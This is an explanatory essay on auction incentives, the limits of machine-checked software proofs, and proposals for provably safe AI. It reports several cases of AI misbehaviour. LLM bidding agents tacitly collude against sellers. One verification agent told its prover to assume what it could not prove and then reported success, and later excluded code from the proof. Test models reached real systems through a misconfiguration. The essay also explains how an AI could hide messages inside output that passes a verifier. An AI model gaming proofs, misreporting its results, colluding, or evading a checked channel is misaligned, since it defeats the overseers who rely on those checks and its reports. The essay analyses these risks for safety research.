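Budgets and repetition are harder to deal with. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $10 and has $80 to spend each day. In the morning, clicks cost $8. In the afternoon, 30 clicks are available at $2. If she bids $10 all day, she spends her budget on 10 morning clicks and makes a profit of $20. If she bids $5, she loses every morning auction, buys all 30 clicks in the afternoon and makes $240. Bidding her true value is therefore not her best strategy over the day, even though each auction is truthful on its own. Software that sets her bids can find the better strategy, but it does so by bidding below her value.

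An advertiser also has to trust the auctioneer, because she usually can't verify that the other bidders exist, let alone what they bid. Lucking-Reiley found the same worry among stamp collectors. One longtime collector told him that he bids conservatively in second-price mail sales, because the dealer would learn from a very high bid something the dealer shouldn't know. The collector sensibly departs from his supposedly dominant strategy because he doubts that the seller will follow the rules.

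### Display ads return to first-price rules

In 2014 the exchanges that sell display ads, such as banners, generally used Vickrey's second-price rule. Google moved its exchange to first-price rules in 2019. Bidders there now have to guess how far below their value they can safely bid. When it switched, Google gave them some help by starting to tell them the lowest bid that would have won (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*).

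Second-price rules work badly when a website offers the same ad space through several exchanges. Suppose the bids are $10 and $4 on one exchange and $7 and $6 on another. Each exchange runs a second-price auction, so the first offers the website $4 and the second offers $6. The website accepts $6, and the advertiser who bid $10 loses to one who bid $7. Both exchanges followed Vickrey's rule, but neither sale was isolated, because the website was choosing between them. If both used first-price rules, they would pass on their winning bids and the website could compare them directly.

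American courts have examined Google's conduct in advertising markets mostly as a question of monopoly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads, and that it had raised the prices of those ads, partly by adjusting its auctions, without meaningful competition to restrain it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolised the markets for display-ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to sell ads. Texas and other states have also alleged that Google secretly manipulated auctions it had described as second-price, which Google denied.

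### Do people see that honesty is best?

The VCG theorem shows that honesty is a bidder's best choice, but not that she will realize this. For the goods to go to the people who value them most, bidders must actually report their true values, a further condition that the proof doesn't use.

Economists can test whether people bid truthfully by running auctions in a laboratory, where the experimenter tells each participant what the item is worth to her and, if she wins, pays her the difference between that value and the price. In second-price auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin ran in the early 1990s, with five or ten bidders, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report these figures in their review of such experiments, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*.

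Bidders who overbid can easily keep making this mistake, because bidding slightly above their value seldom changes the result and so gives them little chance to learn from experience.

Bidders do better in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed-bid one. In theory the two formats are nearly the same, since choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid. Li compared them in 2015 with 144 participants at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed-bid auction, and the other half played ten rounds of the clock auction. Each person's value was an amount between $10 and $110 shared by the whole group, plus a private amount of up to $20.

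To check whether familiarity with ordinary auctions explained the result, Li then had each group play ten rounds of an unusual variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. Finally, participants divided up small cash prizes, some by submitting a ranking of the prizes and others by taking turns to pick one. In all three comparisons, participants chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in the step-by-step version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

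Shah and colleagues report that in the sealed-bid version, about half the participants' bids followed the dominant strategy and about 40% were too high. They also put the results of several experiments on a common scale. The average error was about 9.3% of the average value with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hides rivals' exits, and 3.5% with one that shows them. They reconstructed these percentages from published summaries, so the ranking of the three formats is more reliable than the exact figures.

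### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li explains the difference with obvious strategy-proofness, the stricter property that the incentive auction had for owners of a single station. The honest strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of every alternative, with both results judged from the first point where the two strategies require different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if the honest strategy is obviously dominant for everyone.

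A bidder values an item at $10 in a clock auction, and the price has reached $6. Quitting now gets her nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if she stays and plans to quit at $10. Once the price passes $10, staying can only get her nothing or lose her money. So at every price, the honest choice is at least as good as the alternative, whatever her rivals do.

With sealed bids, she has to choose between $10 and $11 in advance. Bidding $10 is never worse, but she can't see this by comparing its worst result with the best result of bidding $11. At worst, a $10 bid loses and she gets nothing, while at best an $11 bid wins at a very low price, say $1, and she makes $9. She has to notice that a $10 bid would also have won at $1, and then make the same check for every other possible rival bid. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) identifies this case-by-case comparison as the step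 that a clock auction makes unnecessary.

Li proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly the outcomes that an auctioneer can achieve when her only binding promises are ones that a single participant could catch her breaking. This result is closely related to the credibility trilemma. It means that a clock auction helps bidders who don't trust the seller, as well as those who can't follow the proof.

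The theory probably doesn't fully explain why clocks work. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which participants submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the result. They had nothing left to decide, so the auction was no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed-bid auction. The clock still removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and the clock auction with visible exits. Watching the price rise may help people see what a slightly different bid would have done. If so, a seller could get part of the benefit by changing the display.

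### Misreporting in school and job matching

Mechanisms without prices have the same difficulty, and researchers can observe people using them to make very important decisions. In *deferred acceptance*, applicants rank schools or jobs. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, and those it rejects apply to the next choice on their lists, until there are no more applications to make. Ranking one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for applicants, because a rejection never reduces their chances at the next school. Under the older Boston system, a rejection could reduce those chances because other schools might fill up in the meantime, so families who remember such a system may reasonably be suspicious.

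*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones of the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. He found that a nontrivial share of applicants submitted rankings that didn't match their preferences, although the system is well known and the stakes are high. Such studies usually have to infer applicants' true preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a clearer case in Israel, where applicants to graduate programmes in psychology could rank the same programme with and without funding. The funding came with no obligations, yet applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their lists, which could lose them money and gain them nothing.

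Many matching systems have no version that makes it obvious that honesty is best. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for some school priorities, and Li proved the same for a well-known method of trading houses or other indivisible goods with three or more people. A school district can therefore have a rule under which honesty is best but be unable to make this obvious through the order of choices alone, so it has to rely on explanation.

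### Language models as bidders

A software bidder might not need the explanation. Tests of language models give quite different answers depending on the age of the model. Zhu and colleagues ran second-price auctions among three copies of the same model, with values from $0 to $49, and then repeated them with a clock. These are the average differences between bid and value for four older models:

| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
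|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models bid too little in these auctions, whereas people mostly bid too much. This is possibly because the models' most common written plan was to bid just under the value to keep some profit, which is sensible in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o's plans included this strategy about as often under second-price rules (68%) as under first-price rules (66%), so it seems to have followed a habit regardless of the payment rule.

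Adding a short explanation to the instructions, that a bid determines whether the bidder wins and not what she pays, reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse. In a school-matching test, the same models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, and one reassurance about rejections reduced this to 0.2%.

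Newer models hardly need such help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by an average of 3 cents in the sealed-bid auction. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5 mini stated the right strategy outright instead of completing the clock auction's repeated decisions, so there are no clock-auction bids from it.

Language models' accuracy can still depend on how the rules are worded. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by an average of $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them under this wording, it derived the correct formula for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of one's value. If many companies used the same model, they would all make this mistake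 in the same sale, whereas human errors would partly cancel out.

### Asking a model what the packages are worth

Language models might also help with two preconditions that spectrum bidders struggle to meet, costless valuation and complete package values. A bidder who can't price a million packages may still be able to describe what she wants in ordinary language. A model acting as her proxy could turn that description into package values and ask her about uncertain cases. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated package auction. The best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth of the questions that a classical method needed.

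*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports a similar improvement in assigning students to courses, where the method produced better allocations with less effort from the students. It recommends careful testing before adoption, as was done with the course-assignment system it builds on.

Easier questions don't fully restore VCG's guarantee, because a proxy supplies estimates instead of exact values. As with Nisan and Ronen's approximate allocations, a bidder may gain by giving answers that steer the computer towards a result she prefers. She also has to trust the proxy with everything she knows about her values. A dishonest auctioneer who supplies the proxy could learn much more from it than from a sealed bid.

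### Bidders that go easy on each other

Better bidding software does not make bidders act independently, and it may make them less independent. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for 300 rounds in first-price auctions for an item they valued equally. Competition should push both bids up to that value and leave no profit. Some agents' instructions reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments, and others' reminded them that higher bids win more often. Both reminders are true, and neither mentions cooperating with a rival. Over 24 runs, each agent in the first group earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% in the second. The seller therefore received about 77% of the value from the first group and 99% from the second.

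That experiment dates from March 2024, but more capable models still show the behaviour. In a related test, two agents set prices for competing products, and GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under full competition and 33.75 under a monopoly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one doesn't prevent high prices, because the smaller one may follow the larger one's lead. Its agents did respond to plain-language instructions, so a company may be able to make its software compete by instructing it to.

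In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the colluding sellers often made less profit overall.

None of these experiments used VCG, and a second-price rule would change the incentives. It could well make collusion more stable, as in Rothkopf's example of the bribed bidder. Auction rules can forbid such agreements between companies. It is less clear what the rules can do when two rivals never communicate but use the same model with similar instructions, and it bids less aggressively against itself.

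## Finding where a software proof stops

Auction designers mostly gave up the guarantee of VCG's theorem because they couldn't meet its preconditions. Some software engineers have met the preconditions of their proofs, and programs with machine-checked proofs now run in web browsers, operating systems and an experimental helicopter. These programs still have bugs, and several groups have searched for them and published what they found. Software therefore offers unusually good evidence about where a working guarantee stops applying.

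### What a machine-checked proof covers

To verify a program formally, engineers write a specification and a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker, itself a program, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Ten AI agents, for example, wrote and verified a file-compression library called lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes.me, reproduces one of the library's main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. Testing could never cover every such input. But a compressor that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, just as 1 and 14 satisfied Smith's specification for factoring. The agents therefore needed further theorems about the compression format.

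Specifications differ greatly in strength. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. For some ciphers and hash functions, the agents proved that the code computes the intended function. For all the network protocols and schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they proved little more than the absence of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array, and a program without such errors can still give the wrong answer every time.

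A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, the processor works as the model describes, and any unverified code the program calls behaves as expected. The proof checker must be sound too, but this is rarely the main worry. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone who doubts the proofs to worry about the other assumptions first, since computers are very good at checking proofs.

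### seL4 and its list of exclusions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that its C code meets an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proofs and supporting libraries ran to some 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C, according to Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. When the team later added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

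Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and work on tools took another nine. The team later proved that the kernel enforces access rights and can keep programs in separate partitions. It also verified the compiled code on some processors, so users of those processors needn't trust the compiler.

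The team publishes a list of what the proofs assume:

| Part of the system | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a consistent state |
| Hardware | It works as modelled, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
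| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or never overwrite the kernel |
| Information leaks | The model includes every channel through which a secret could escape |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay confidential. The team presents the list as a strength because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code.

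Unlike VCG and complements, the preconditions on this list can hold together in a system that people want, though some require extra work. For example, if a device can write directly to memory, the system's builder has to verify its driver as well. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, some properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations, so a buyer needs to check the exact version.

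### Attacks on a verified drone

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested such software against a red team of professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The red team first spent six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code. They could crash the operator's computer, take over the quadcopter's controls and make it ignore its operator in flight.

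Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory-safe, dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in wirelessly.

In the second phase, the researchers ran seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer. They put the critical code in one partition and Linux with an unverified camera application in the other. They gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition. The red team destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape from the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, also withstood the attacks.

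The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and its wireless tests excluded physical attacks. Jamming could still have kept messages from reaching the quadcopter. The proofs also didn't protect the camera application, so a drone that needed its camera to avoid trees might have crashed even though every theorem was true.

Two of the three people who reported these results worked at DARPA. A failed six-week attack also doesn't show that no attack exists. The original quadcopter had no security, so some of the improvement must have come from ordinary measures such as authentication. The second phase is better evidence for the proofs, because attackers who were already inside the computer got no further than seL4's theorem allows. A well-written unverified kernel might also have stopped them for six weeks, but nobody tested one.

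### Bugs in compilers, servers and cryptography

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct in three person-years. About 32,000 of its 42,000 lines are proof. John Regehr and his colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and by 2011 they had found 325 bugs across them. The bugs in CompCert were in its front end, which Leroy had not yet verified, and in its model of the hardware.

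Every other compiler tested also had bugs in its middle stages, which optimise the program. Testing found none in those stages of CompCert, despite using about six years of processor time. This contrast is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues published a study of three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers and have to stay consistent when some fail. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found no errors in the verified protocols, but some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

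The cryptographic library HACL\* has a longer record. According to Bhargavan (2026), *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the library's 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, accompanied by 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1.3% as large as the generated code.

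The kirancodes.me post describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip without being told that the code was verified. The agent ran more than 105 million tests over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did crash the archive parser, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file whose header claimed a size of several exabytes.

The agent also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs. To store n bytes, it requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If a file header gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read a vast amount of data into a 23-byte space. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, and every proof about running a Lean program assumed that it wasn't there.

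The bugs are always outside the proof partly by definition, because if code provably meets its specification and still misbehaves, the fault must lie in the specification, the tools or some other assumption. The more informative finding is that extensive searching found so few bugs, most of them in small, identifiable pieces of code.

### Secrets that leak through timing

A specification can also omit a whole kind of behaviour, such as timing. Suppose a program checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. Someone can prove that it accepts the right PIN and rejects all others. But an attacker who can time it precisely will notice that it runs slightly longer when the first digit is right. She can find each digit in at most ten tries, and the whole PIN in at most 40 instead of 10,000. The proof remains correct because its specification covers only which PINs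 the program accepts.

Processors can leak secrets in a similar way even when a program contains no such shortcut. In January 2018 researchers disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts executing them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time reads from various addresses to infer what the processor fetched and, from that, a secret.

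seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that its hardware model includes all such channels, and the team states openly that it does not. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores information but not timing. The theorems about functional correctness and access rights don't need this assumption, so a timing attack leaves them intact. But a customer who hears that seL4 provably protects secrets may expect more than the theorem offers.

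Changing the source code doesn't fully solve the problem. Cryptographers write code whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, but Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes undo this. Engineers therefore have to check the compiled program. Philipp had his agents run two timing-analysis tools on most of the ciphers and treat any leak as a failure. Such tests can find leaks but cannot prove there are none.

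### What AI has changed

Until recently, few organisations could afford proofs like seL4's. Now AI agents can write very large proofs in days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to produce such a proof.

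Work on software soon reached a similar scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a program and watch for crashes, and turned each into a theorem that no input under 64 MB makes the program crash, violate memory safety or fail one of its own checks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

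These theorems cover 239 entry points on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most users run these libraries on other kinds of processor. A library that never crashes may also return wrong results.

In November Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote more than three million lines of proof. The binary they verified was a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages and did not include all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

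Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, the instruction set of most PCs. The same approach works for programs in any language. But it requires trusting models of the processor and Linux, and somebody has to check both against the real systems.

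Philipp gives the clearest figures for human working time. A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write one quantum-resistant scheme and prove it free of run-time errors. The agents did comparable work with about six hours of human supervision. From this single comparison, he estimates that the agents cut human working time by a factor of 20 to 40, counting review and the preparation of their instructions. The whole collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all of which the prover accepted.

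AI also adds a new way for a proof to go wrong. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove something, it told the prover to assume it and then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but the agent later excluded troublesome code from the proof. Some code has to be outside the proof, so he couldn't ban exclusions and had to review them himself. Anyone who accepts a proof from an AI agent needs to check that the agent hasn't added an assumption or weakened the theorem.

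### Is the specification now the scarce part?

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, so a mathematician can check that the statement expresses what Fermat meant and leave the 13 million lines of proof to the computer. Few programs have such a short specification. Fisher and colleagues point out that correctness is easy to state for a compiler, since the compiled program must behave as the source code allows, but that nobody can state concisely what a correct microkernel does.

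Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have some interest in saying so, but Succinct's team reports the same experience in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The team found the trusted definitions harder to write than the proofs, and spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them.

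Two of Philipp's bugs show why this work is hard to delegate. In one, an agent encoded two bits per number in a cryptographic scheme, which is right for the smallest version and wrong for the larger ones. In the other, an agent swapped two values in the formula that SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, uses to derive its keys. A precise public standard existed in both cases, but the prover accepted all the code because the specifications didn't include the rules the agents had broken.

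Still, people don't always have to write a specification from scratch. Anthropic and Theorem got theirs from existing tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents a tool that translates programs from one proof language to another and derives each specification automatically from the original. Much everyday programming changes how code works without changing what it does, so the old version can serve as the specification, although any mistakes in it will carry over. Donaldson, who has funding from the British research agency ARIA to verify the software that runs language models, chose that target partly because a model's output is a well-defined mathematical function.

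The claim therefore seems right for new software, especially where people disagree about what it should do, but less so for translations, optimisations and simple properties such as not crashing. Even where a specification is easy to get, other obstacles remain. Donaldson notes that language models can't remove the theoretical limits on automatic verification, and that only people with access to the strongest models get the full benefit. No one has yet measured how engineers divide their time among specifications, models and proofs across many projects.

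### State the boundary, then test outside it

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) asks people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified", and to list what is trusted, what is proven and what is not. In October 2025, for example, Succinct announced a joint project to verify all the core components of a virtual machine. Cody Gunton later explained that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the machine, and described gaps that had only recently come to light.

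The boundary can move whenever someone edits the code. Bhargavan's company therefore reruns the proofs before accepting any change and records which modules and properties they cover.

Such a list shows engineers where to test. In HACL\*, a day of testing the 1,800 lines of connecting code is likely to reveal more than a day on the 135,000 generated lines. The tests also have to run on the machines people use. Bhargavan himself introduced a bug into a newer library, in code that runs only on processors lacking a certain feature. The modern machines he tested on had the feature, so they never ran that code.

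Specifications need tests from an independent source, because an agent that misreads a standard can write the same mistake into the code, the specification and its own tests. The official test cases for the larger versions of the scheme caught Philipp's encoding error, but those for the smallest version did not. The SSH error went undetected during the opening exchange with OpenSSH, a program other people had written from the same standard, and appeared only when the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

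## Judging proposals for provably safe AI

Proofs like seL4's cover what a program computes. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that an AI system will not harm people. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that such proofs would soon be feasible and that nothing else could guarantee control of an AI more capable than its makers.

### Proof as a condition of acting

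Proofs are easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. A complete checker for the proof language MetaMath takes about 300 lines of Python. An AI system can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, however clever or hostile it is. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, while people kept control of the checker and the specification.

The proposal is to build proof checkers into hardware. A processor would run only programs that carried a proof of meeting its rules, and a drone or a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. Terrorists who wanted an AI to help them make and spread a virus would have to get past checks on the design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones. The plan needs every maker of powerful hardware to take part, so it includes a compulsory global standard.

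Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

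But a proof that a machine is safe can exist without anyone being able to write it down. You can prove a true property of a finite machine by checking every state, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also applies only to the machine as modelled, and an attacker may interfere with the physical one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that parts of their plan don't exist yet, and list rigorous models of hardware and of tampering among the problems to solve.

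Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this plan and several related ones into a common framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the framework, a guaranteed safe system consists of an AI and three further parts:

- The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the set of probability distributions over what might happen next.
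- The specification ψ gives every policy π (a rule for choosing actions) a score between 0 and 1 under a given world model. The score might be the probability that a power grid stays up all day.
- The verifier V computes or estimates that score.

The system qualifies if V(π, *m*) falls within a range that society has agreed to accept. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it affects anything.

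Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
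| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Proposals for provably safe AI call for a verifier at level 8 or above, while ordinary testing reaches levels 1 to 3. A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model, which is a simulator that nobody can inspect, applies only to the simulator.

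### Five preconditions, taken in pairs

To get from this framework to an AI that really does no harm, at least five things have to be true. All of them are within reach in some settings:

| Precondition | An easy case | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| The world model is accurate enough | The inputs a program can receive | How people will act on advice |
| The specification captures the harm | Nobody logs in without valid credentials | The AI never gives harmful advice |
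| Someone can find the proof | A small controller over a few seconds | A large system over several years |
| The AI acts only through the checked channel | A solver that returns a timetable | An agent with internet access |
| Developers accept the check | A cheap check that the law requires | A costly check that rivals can skip |

The longer a system runs, the more accurate its world model must be to support the same guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours.

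One proposal is to approve an AI only for a short period, after which it must be approved again or switch to a safe mode. That suits a grid controller with a reliable backup. It doesn't help with harm that starts during the approved period and shows up later, such as the release of a virus.

A model broad enough to cover the important harms may also be too big to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues met this problem with much simpler machines. One answer is to describe the world loosely but correctly. For example, the engineers of a delivery robot in a hospital corridor can't predict where people will walk, so they assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, a person can cover 1 metre in that time. The robot will therefore never hit anyone while moving if it keeps 1 metre plus its own braking distance away from people. The proof is short,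 and it holds wherever people walk, as long as they stay within the assumed speed.

This assumption makes the robot so cautious that it can't move at all in a corridor where people pass within half a metre. For a system that gives advice, an equally safe assumption would be that readers may do anything after reading a message, and then no message is provably harmless. Engineers can narrow the assumption to allow the system more actions, but their model of human behaviour then has to be accurate, which is the difficulty they were trying to avoid.

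The specification affects how much the world model has to cover. A rule about login credentials concerns only the computer, but a rule against harmful advice concerns everything the advice might lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues say the rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden topics. But a capable AI pursuing a goal may then find harmful actions the list doesn't mention, so the more capable the AI is, the more accurate the substitute has to be.

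An AI could also use the checked channel to hide a message or code inside an acceptable delivery schedule. Supporters of the framework have proposed requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. If 1,024 schedules are acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits. Most useful requests, such as writing a letter or planning a project, have a vast number of acceptable answers.

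The channel that the verifier checks must also be the only way the system can act, because a verifier can't protect anyone from actions that bypass it. In several cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the AI models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

A strict check that rejects many useful actions gives developers a reason to avoid it, while a lenient one gives the public less protection. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall because developers can reuse a good specification and good verification tools across AI systems. That seems plausible for the cost of checking, but developers would still lose the useful actions that the check rejects.

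### Weighing many theories at once

A system could consider many world models instead of trusting one, and rely on the pessimistic ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove results about this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. Anyone who always goes by the most pessimistic member will never underestimate the danger. Ignoring members whose theories fit the evidence badly can keep the committee from forbidding everything.

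Each theory starts with a prior probability. Its probability after the evidence, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to what actually happened. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times and for all actions:

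true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts

Suppose there are three theories, which began with equal priors of one third:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance that an action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

With α at 0.1, the system drops theory C because its 5% share is less than a tenth of the total. The limit on harm is then 2%, but the theorem requires δ to be above 0.3, so it supports this limit with less than 70% confidence. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 1/60, which keeps theory C and raises the limit to 60%. A weighted average of the three predictions is 3.6%.

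The true theory must be on the list, since otherwise its prior is zero and no positive α is small enough. If it is missing, then with plenty of independent data of the same kind, the posterior probability will concentrate on the listed theories closest to the truth. These may predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. For example, a theory of radar echoes that left out the moon would have predicted the echoes at Thule well until the moon rose.

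Lengthening the list, the obvious remedy, makes the guarantee harder to use. With a million equally likely theories and 95% confidence, α must be below one in 20 million. Any theory that keeps even that share of the probability can then block an action. Each time the system considers an action, it must also search all the theories it has kept for the one under which that action is most dangerous.

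Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory of the evidence will generally be too large to compute with efficiently, and that working out which theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior. They hope that trained neural networks can make good estimates, and that partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, can replace complete ones. Relying on estimates adds the risk that the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

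They tested the method in a small game. In each round an agent chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and ends. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the simple weighted average.

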